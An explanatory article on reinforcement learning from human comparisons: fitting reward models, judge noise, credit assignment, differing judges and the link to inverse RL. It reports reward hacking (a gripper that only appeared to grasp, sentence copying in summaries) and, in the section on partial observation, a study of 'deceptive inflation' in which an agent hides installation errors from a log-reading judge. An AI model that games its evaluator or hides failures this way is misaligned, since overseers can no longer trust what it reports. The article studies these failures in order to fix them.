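# Reinforcement learning from human comparisons: how the reward model is learned and used, and when a single offline pass fails

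## What it means to learn a goal from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to do things that people can judge but cannot easily specify. People look at two pieces of the machine's behaviour and say which is better. A program fits a scoring function, the reward model, to many such answers, and the machine then trains to behave in ways that score highly. Researchers first developed the method on robots and video games. It is now used most in language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

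The judges see only a sample of behaviour, often from early in training. A reward model can agree with all their comparisons and still assign high reward to behaviour that none of them saw and all of them would reject. Whether this happens depends a good deal on when the comparisons are made and what the agent does afterwards.

### A robot that should do a backflip

Hopper, a standard test body in robotics simulation, has a torso, a single leg and three motors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught it to do backflips from 900 comparisons. Most of the field's vocabulary is easy to explain with this example.

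The *agent* is whatever chooses the robot's movements. At each time step it receives an *observation*, such as the height of the torso and the speed of each joint, and returns an *action*, which for Hopper is a setting for each motor. Theoretical work usually refers to the *state*, which is a complete description of the situation, whereas an observation may leave things out. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on an observation. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of observations and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory; the Hopper segments lasted one to two seconds.

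Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. The return is averaged because both the policy and the environment can involve chance. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next, but somebody has to design the reward.

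OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a reward function that the team wrote by hand for a simulated robot's backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed), where motor effort is a term for how hard the motors drive the joints. The function took two hours to write, and it does make the robot flip. But nothing in it refers to landing, or to finishing one flip before starting the next, and the team found the result much less elegant than the robot trained from comparisons, which lands upright and flips again. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because it covers a single behaviour and the method's inventors both gave the feedback and judged the outcome.

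### Why people compare instead of scoring or demonstrating

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four problems with hand-written rewards. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can simply cover the dirt up. Second, the reward has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and these aims can conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in cancer treatment, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle one, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several goals compete, the designer must decide how much each is worth relative to the others, which may not be known.

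Demonstrations avoid the need to write the goal as a formula. A person performs the task, and an algorithm either copies the actions or infers a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning). But someone has to be able to perform the task, and people have little practice at controlling a body like Hopper's, let alone making it do a backflip. Demonstrating is even harder in swarm robotics. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, note that an expert can hardly impersonate one small robot among many, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. Their method only requires the expert to tell a better behaviour from a worse one. Demonstrations also limit what the algorithm can learn, as Wirth and colleagues observe, because when every trajectory comes from the expert, the algorithm gets no feedback on any others and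 cannot improve on the expert.

The remaining option is to ask people for numbers, such as seven out of ten for that flip. People can judge more accurately by comparing than by scoring, even though any two scores also show which item is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, randomly assigned to give either numbers or comparisons. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison was faster and produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, but the difference in errors varied widely. The error rates were 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores on distances between cities, 6% and 18% on areas of circles, and 29% and 31% on advertising taglines. The taglines had no right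 answer, so "error" there meant disagreement among the judges. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. Christiano and colleagues also found, in their work with robots, that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

A comparison carries a single bit of information, while a score out of 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues analyzed the error from each method for d items, n answers and noise of standard deviation σ. With scores, the squared error per item shrinks as dσ²/n. With comparisons, it shrinks at the same rate but is multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Comparisons therefore give a smaller error only when people make them with sufficiently little noise, and Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

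Comparisons also lack an absolute scale, so a ranking of ten failed backflips doesn't show that all ten failed. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. However, the comparisons alone gave only an order in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the ratings to tie that order to a 1–5 scale.

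A judge can compare single actions or whole trajectories. To say whether Hopper should have bent or straightened its knee at a given instant, the judge has to foresee everything that happens next. Wirth and colleagues regard comparisons of trajectories as the least demanding kind, because the judge can see how things turned out. But the algorithm must then work out which moments in the preferred trajectory deserve the credit.

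### The pipeline in six steps

1. Run a policy, which at the start may be untrained and more or less random, and record its trajectories. Existing recordings can serve instead.
2. Cut the trajectories into segments and pair them up.
3. Show each pair to a person, who says which segment is better, and store the answer.
4. Fit the reward model to the stored answers. It is usually a neural network that gives every step a score, and fitting adjusts it until the segments that people preferred tend to have the higher totals. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger gap in score means a more lopsided preference.
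5. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of a reward from the environment.
6. Either stop and put the policy to use, or go back to step 1 and record the new policy's behaviour.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the first phase of the *two-phase pipeline*, and step 5 makes up the second. The *true reward* is the reward function that would express what the judges actually want. It is unknown except in synthetic experiments where a program with a known reward function answers in place of the judges.

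A reward model is one of several things that can be learned from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues also describe methods that search directly for a policy consistent with the judge's answers, and methods that learn to predict which of two actions the judge would prefer. The advantage of a reward model is that, once fitted, it can score new behaviour without anyone watching, so 900 answers can be enough for 70 hours of practice. This also creates a problem, because the model gives a score to any behaviour, including kinds that no person has compared.

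### From a maze robot to language models

The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues was already a loop. The robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm used the rankings to estimate the return, which guided the search for the next policy to show. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on one robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to move in step, and they aimed to use only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed the approach further, again for experts who can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour.

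Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced long demonstrations with pairs of short segments that began in the same state. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and inferred that policy instead of a reward. Because their expert was a program, the results on four benchmark problems are weak evidence of how people would answer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the short segments, dropped the common starting state, and used deep neural networks, so they didn't need hand-picked features to describe behaviour.

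Researchers then applied the method to language models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports tuning a model with 774 million parameters on human judgments, 60,000 of them for summarisation alone. In OpenAI's 2020 follow-up, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared two summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The policy was then trained against that reward model with a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting away from the model it started as. InstructGPT, released in 2022, was trained in a similar way to follow written instructions in general. Yu and colleagues credit it with making reinforcement learning irreplaceable for fitting language models to human intentions. The motive was the same as with the swarm robots. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers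 cannot write down a precise objective for a model's outputs, so they use preference data as a proxy. The method remains in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers, and in robotics *SENIOR* (2025) applies preference-based learning to six simulated manipulation tasks and four real-world ones.

### What "offline" can mean

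The word *offline* causes some confusion in this literature, because it can describe the comparisons, the agent, or both.

The comparisons are offline when people make all of them before policy training begins. The agent can still act in its environment without limit. Hopper, for example, could keep jumping in its simulator for 70 hours while the reward model scored every step, with no person watching. Christiano and colleagues use "offline reward predictor training" in this sense, for a variant of their method in which people make comparisons only at the start.

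An agent is offline when it cannot act in the environment during training and has to learn from recorded trajectories. This might be sensible when the agent would operate an expensive machine or choose a medical treatment. People can still answer new questions about the recordings during training.

Both conditions hold in the batch setting that Wirth and colleagues describe, where an algorithm goes through the cycle once and computes a policy from existing trajectories and preferences.

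A *single-pass offline pipeline* here means one in which people finish comparing before policy training starts and the reward model does not change after that. The policy can train in a simulator or from recordings. The term can also cover a language model that produces new text throughout training. In OpenAI's summarisation work, the policy went through a million episodes, writing a summary and receiving a score in each. Such a run would be offline if none of the new summaries went back to a person for comparison.

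### Misgeneralisation after deployment

Misgeneralisation after deployment means scoring well on the training data but then behaving badly in the situations where the policy ends up acting. For a policy in a simulator, "deployment" can start within the same training run, and the problem may begin once the policy's behaviour has moved away from the clips that people compared.

Suppose that all 900 Hopper comparisons had used clips of an untrained robot. No clip would show a complete flip or a landing, so people would tend to pick whichever clip had more backward rotation. A reward model that rewarded only backward rotation would predict their answers very well, but it would have the same gap as the hand-written formula, since a policy that tumbled along the floor forever could get an excellent return. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong, where an agent trained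 only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

Bad behaviour can also come from the comparisons themselves rather than from poor generalisation. OpenAI's labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, because the company had only asked them to check accuracy, and the models learned to copy. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. A reward model that reproduced the judges' answers perfectly would have rewarded both behaviours. To address the gripper problem, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

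## Phase one: fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Fitting a reward model is supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict the answers attached to its training examples. Each example is a pair of segments, and the answer is a person's choice between them. Nobody supplies the correct reward for any single step, so training has to infer the rewards from the choices, which requires an assumption about how people choose.

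### From one answer to a loss

A program draws two segments of equal length from the recorded trajectories and shows them to a judge as short clips. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the judge can pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program drops the pairs that the judge could not compare and stores each of the others with a label (μ₁, μ₂). The label is (1, 0) if the judge preferred clip 1, (0, 1) if the judge preferred clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

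The reward model scores every step of both clips, and the program adds up the scores to get two totals, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between the totals into a probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The probability is one half when the two totals are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ increases relative to the other total. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly determines the predicted chance that one beats the other. The sums have no discount factor, so a reward counts the same wherever it occurs in the clip.

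The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities match the answers. For one pair it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

and training adjusts the reward model to make the sum over all stored pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the scores in clip 1 add up to 3.0 and those in clip 2 to 1.5. The gap of 1.5 gives P ≈ 0.82. If the judge preferred clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the judge preferred clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.70. The gradient with respect to the gap is also larger when the judge preferred clip 2, because it is proportional to the difference between the label and the predicted probability, which is 0.82 in that case and 0.18 in the other.

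Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 ≈ 0.79, and the loss for the expected answer rises slightly, to about 0.24. The assumption matters much more when the gap is large. If the totals differ by 10 and the judge presses the wrong key, the plain loss is about 10, which can outweigh dozens of correct answers. With the 10% assumption, the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. A fixed 10% treats all judges alike, whereas *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each judge a separate probability of following the Bradley–Terry model and assumes random answers the rest of the time.

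Another difficulty is that if every answer about a pair favours the same clip, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the clips' predicted rewards becomes. Most pairs get only one answer, so this applies to nearly all of them, and a network trained on few labels can become very confident on little evidence. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) softens the labels from (1, 0) to (1 − ε, ε), so that the loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.9 for ε = 0.05. The method scored 34.8% higher than the next best on average over six simulated tasks, but it also changed how the policy was trained, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the softer labels.

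### What the 2017 algorithm added

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three. Each model learns from its own random sample of the stored answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalises each model's scores, averages them, and gives the final reward a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Any other mean would work as well, because adding the same amount to every step raises both totals in a comparison equally and changes no prediction.

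To limit memorisation, the program holds back a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the answers from each model's training and penalises large network weights. It adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

The ensemble also helps choose which pairs to show people. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each model predict the human's preference, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. The existing answers should provide the least information about these pairs. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

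"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each has a known reward function, which was hidden from the agent and used only for scoring. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a short description of the task. The judges took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours per task.

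With 700 human labels per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, the agents improved on most of them but often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

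In two cases, human answers worked better than answers computed from the true reward. The instructions for Ant, a four-legged robot, asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved a useful intermediate goal. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

The team also taught behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the 900 comparisons for Hopper's backflip, they used 800 to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with the traffic. Team members again judged the comparisons, and the evidence of success is video.

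### Clips against frames, and comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in these tests. Agents did poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. Two of the other tests are relevant to how to ask for comparisons.

In the first experiment, the team replaced clips with single time steps on the robot tasks, and performance fell considerably. They would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Human judges need a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grows in proportion to the length of the clip. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which answering time had begun to grow proportionally.

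In the other test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the totals are hard to predict when the size of the rewards varies widely. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Since no people took part, the test shows only how easily a network learns from each type of answer.

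### Spreading one answer over many steps

Each robot clip in the 2017 experiments had between 15 and 60 time steps, which all shared one label. Because a clip's total score is the sum of its steps' scores, each comparison raises the score of every step in the preferred clip equally and lowers the score of every step in the other. If a person prefers a clip of Hopper crouching, jumping and landing to one of Hopper lying on the floor, the crouch gets as much credit as the landing. The model can learn to score them differently only from other comparisons, such as one in which Hopper crouches and then falls over. The difficulty of working out which steps deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

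*PAWS* (2026) points out that many different step-by-step rewards add up to the same total and so fit the same human comparison equally well. It also notes that the reward model learns from whole segments but is then used to score single steps during policy training. *PAWS* avoids this mismatch by scoring whole segments in both phases.

Another approach is to add information about which steps matter. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked at the rewards that the standard method learned for a robot arm closing a box. The learned rewards were almost flat within each segment, while the true reward varied a good deal. Flat rewards can produce the same totals as varied ones, so the loss does not directly favor the varied ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the flatness to the loss, which they say stops changing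 the rewards once the preferred segment has the higher total, but its effect fades gradually and never reaches zero.

Their remedy uses a single expert demonstration. For each step in a labelled segment, the program finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and records its distance d from the step. It then gives the step a weight of e^(−d/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and rescales the segment's weights to add up to 1. With τ = 1, three steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, so most of the credit goes to the steps that resemble what the expert did.

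Gao and colleagues tested this on eight robot manipulation tasks, with policies trained from recordings. With 100 labels, the average success rate was 62%, compared with 45% for the standard method. With 200 labels, it was 69%, compared with 42%. The standard method did not improve with twice as many labels, as one would expect if the number of labels was not the main obstacle. Box-closing improved the most with 100 labels, from 2% to 47%. On one task, pulling a handle, a rival method that uses ranked lists of segments did better at both label counts.

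The comparison is not entirely even, because the standard method had no demonstration to learn from. The remedy also needs a demonstration from someone who can perform the task, or in these tests from an already trained policy, and avoiding that need is part of the reason for using comparisons.

### Whether people add up rewards

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the judge compares some quantity, usually the total reward within each clip. If people compare something else, collecting more answers will only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Held-out answers may not reveal the mistake either, because they come from the same people.

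*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the total reward within a clip its *partial return* and argues that people often judge clips by something else. Suppose an agent moves on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, although most would surely choose the one that makes progress.

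Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V(s) for the best return available from state s. In an environment without chance,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

If the goal is five steps away, V(start) is −5. After two steps towards the goal, V(end) is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away from it, V(end) is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses regret, with lower regret being better, the clip that moves towards the goal is preferred with probability 0.98.

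When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision, not its result. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

To test which model better fits human comparisons, the researchers taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earns $50 at its destination, loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and pays for each stretch of road. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret fit these comparisons better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, the models typically assigned probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.54, respectively, to the answer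 a person actually gave.

The difference also mattered less with more data. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were between 18 and 90 comparisons, but both models always did with about 180 or more.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why the standard method can work even if it misdescribes how people judge. When people judge by regret and data is unlimited, the method learns the *optimal advantage*, which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. The best action in each state scores 0, and every other action scores below 0 by the amount of return it loses.

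The advantage is not the true reward, but it has the same best policies, because an agent that always takes the best action collects 0 at every step and no agent can collect more. It also makes learning faster, because the score for each action immediately reflects the reward that action will lose later. But the advantage is specific to one environment. If the walls of the grid were moved, the true reward would still apply, while the advantage could favour the wrong actions.

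Real data give only an estimate of the advantage, in which the best action might score +0.1 in some states and −0.1 in others. An agent that can loop through +0.1 states will do so forever and never deliver anything. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared this misuse of the estimate with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

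One partial fix is to extend segments past the end of an episode, into steps with zero reward, so that the comparisons help set the zero point of the reward scale. This brought the best scores closer to zero, but they did not reach it.

The problem with circles does not arise in the usual training of chatbots, because developers treat each reply as a complete task and train the model to produce the reply with the highest score. Scores therefore don't accumulate across replies. Knox and colleagues observe that this procedure works unchanged if the score is really an advantage.

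The more thorough remedy is to fit the reward with the regret formula from the start. This takes a lot of computation, because V depends on the reward and must be re-estimated whenever the reward changes. *SP3O* (2026) objects that judges would also need to understand how the environment responds to every action, and proposes an intermediate model that gives some weight to future prospects but requires less knowledge.

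Another option is to get people to answer according to whichever preference model the algorithm assumes, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) develops training procedures and interfaces for doing so. Christiano and colleagues had already done something like this informally. Their instructions read "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and they told Atari judges to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Both instructions steer people towards partial return, so the delivery-game results may not carry over directly to the 2017 experiments.

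### Judges with different criteria

A reward model usually learns from many people's answers, with no record of who gave which. Some of the differences between these people are only in reliability. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 judges per task who varied in how noisy and how short-sighted they were, how often they gave the opposite of their real answer, and how readily they called a tie. Xue and colleagues restrained the reward model so strongly that its scores stayed within a narrow range, and gave more weight to the more confident ensemble members. This recovered much of the performance lost to the unreliable judges. But all 100 judges worked from the same true reward, so there was a single right answer to recover.

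Fitting a reward model is harder when people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can either mention or omit the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users who give feedback come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +3.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the Bradley–Terry fit scores mentioning it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 lower than omitting it.

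More data will only confirm the 80%. A population in which everyone mildly disliked the information and answered with some noise would produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by their average value from comparisons alone when hidden differences like this affect the answers.

They also prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method instead ranks the options by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other options. The count reflects how often people prefer an option, but largely not how strongly. Even if a majority favours the more valuable option in every pair, the count can put two options in the wrong order. As in an election, a judge who understands the rule may gain by answering dishonestly.

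The method orders the options correctly if the hidden differences act like noise of the same size and shape on every option. Average value also may not always be a better target, since it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous.

They propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each option, with a probability for each score, instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that judges are applying different criteria. They tested the model on a public dataset of chatbot replies in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without labeling which was which. When trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, one version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the replies themselves. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone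 but fell to 53% for the combined data, so the model had detected the conflict.

They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
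|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, average used | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, low end used | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its range, which gives a poor score to a reply that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other. The range alone did not help. These figures describe reward models only, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on them.

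The remedy shows that judges disagree, but it doesn't sort them into groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two options cannot identify hidden types of judge, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more options.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge with clear and stable wishes can still reward the wrong behaviour if some of it is out of sight. Judges saw the robot gripper from only one camera angle, so they rewarded it when it only appeared to hold its object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation mathematically by assuming that the judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the expected returns under that belief. The standard method ignores the judge's belief, so even with unlimited data it learns how good each trajectory looks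 rather than how good it is.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the judge reads a log. The agent can install normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add a command that hides errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time. A successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −5, because a hidden fault is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0.

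Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5. But suppose that when the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. A hidden failure then appears to be worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, and hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75, so the learned reward is higher for hiding errors than for installing normally. This incentive disappears only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 60%.

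Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's behaviour looks better to the judge than the best policy's does, and the judge overestimates it by more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent does a worse job in order to avoid being underestimated. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the judge tends to take silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that the judge would rather not read.

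They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so the difference between its apparent and true return must be larger. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the truly best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

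As a remedy, they explore building the judge's beliefs into the fitting. If the judge is known to suspect a 10% chance of failure when a log is empty, the program can look for true returns that would explain the judge's answers given that suspicion. They tried this in four small cases with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three.

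In the remaining case, the answers did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons can determine only the average value of the two behaviors, not that the judge would object to one of them. Lang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in one of the three successes and attributed that success to luck.

When there is no such ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But someone still has to find out what real judges believe, and in a complicated environment people don't hold beliefs about every detail. Letting judges see more may be more practical. Lang and colleagues suggest showing judges some trajectories in full and combining those answers with others that are easier to collect. They also suggest finding a way for judges to ask the agent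 about what they could not see, which would require answers the judges can trust.

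## In what sense this is inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would account for evidence of what somebody wants, traditionally demonstrations of their behaviour. Fitting a reward model to comparisons also infers a reward from such evidence, and uses nearly the same mathematics. But demonstrations and comparisons leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, and some of these matter a good deal once a policy trains on it.

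### The classical problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an expert behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. They intended this for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

A policy is optimal if the expert could never do better by taking some other action and then returning to the policy. In a known environment with finitely many states, this condition gives one inequality for each state and each alternative action. Any reward function that satisfies all of these inequalities is a candidate.

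Many reward functions always fit the same expert behaviour. Suppose a corridor has five squares and the expert always walks right, from the first square to the fifth, where the episode ends. A reward of 1 for reaching the fifth square explains this, and so does a reward of 100, or a penalty of 1 for every step. A reward of zero everywhere explains it too, because every behaviour is then optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy*. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they treated the choice of reward function as an optimisation problem, using heuristics to favour the one that separates the expert's policy most clearly from worse ones. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the preference for clear separation is the designers' choice and doesn't come from the data.

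Assuming that the expert acts optimally also causes problems. If the expert lingers needlessly on the third square, the algorithm has to infer a reward that makes lingering there optimal.

### A choice model run backwards

Later methods allow for mistakes by using a choice model, a formula for how likely a person is to do something given what they want. These methods treat the reward as a hidden cause of the person's behavior. For any candidate reward, the choice model gives the probability of what the person did, and this is used to infer which rewards make that behavior likely. Christiano and colleagues likewise describe their reward model as a latent factor that explains the judges' answers.

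A surprising variety of evidence fits this form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe any piece of feedback by the options that the person chose from and by the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases it approaches perfection. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

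Pressing a robot's off switch also counts as a choice, because the person could have left the robot alone. The person chooses what the robot has done so far followed by standing still over what it has done so far followed by whatever it was about to do. This is a comparison of two trajectories, so the robot can lower its estimate of the reward for the one the person rejected.

A person giving a demonstration doesn't list the options they chose from. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person chose from every possible trajectory, but they warn that a program may get an unstated set of options wrong. For example, if a person steering Hopper with a joystick never produces a backflip, a program that counts backflips among the options will infer that the person didn't want one, even if they couldn't do one with the joystick.

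Economists separately developed dynamic discrete choice models, which have almost the same probabilistic structure as inverse reinforcement learning but an entirely different vocabulary. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a labour economist who uses such a model to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept.

### A choice among all trajectories, or between two

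The closest link between demonstrations and comparisons is through *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a popular version from 2008. It assumes that the probability of an expert producing a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat this and the comparison model as two cases of one problem. If chance plays no part in the environment and trajectory 1 has total reward R₁, then

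demonstration: P = e^R₁ / (sum of e^R over all trajectories from the same start)

comparison: P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The two formulas differ only in their denominators. The second is the probability that the expert produces trajectory 1, given that they produce either 1 or 2. It follows from the first because the large sum appears in the probabilities of both trajectories and cancels.

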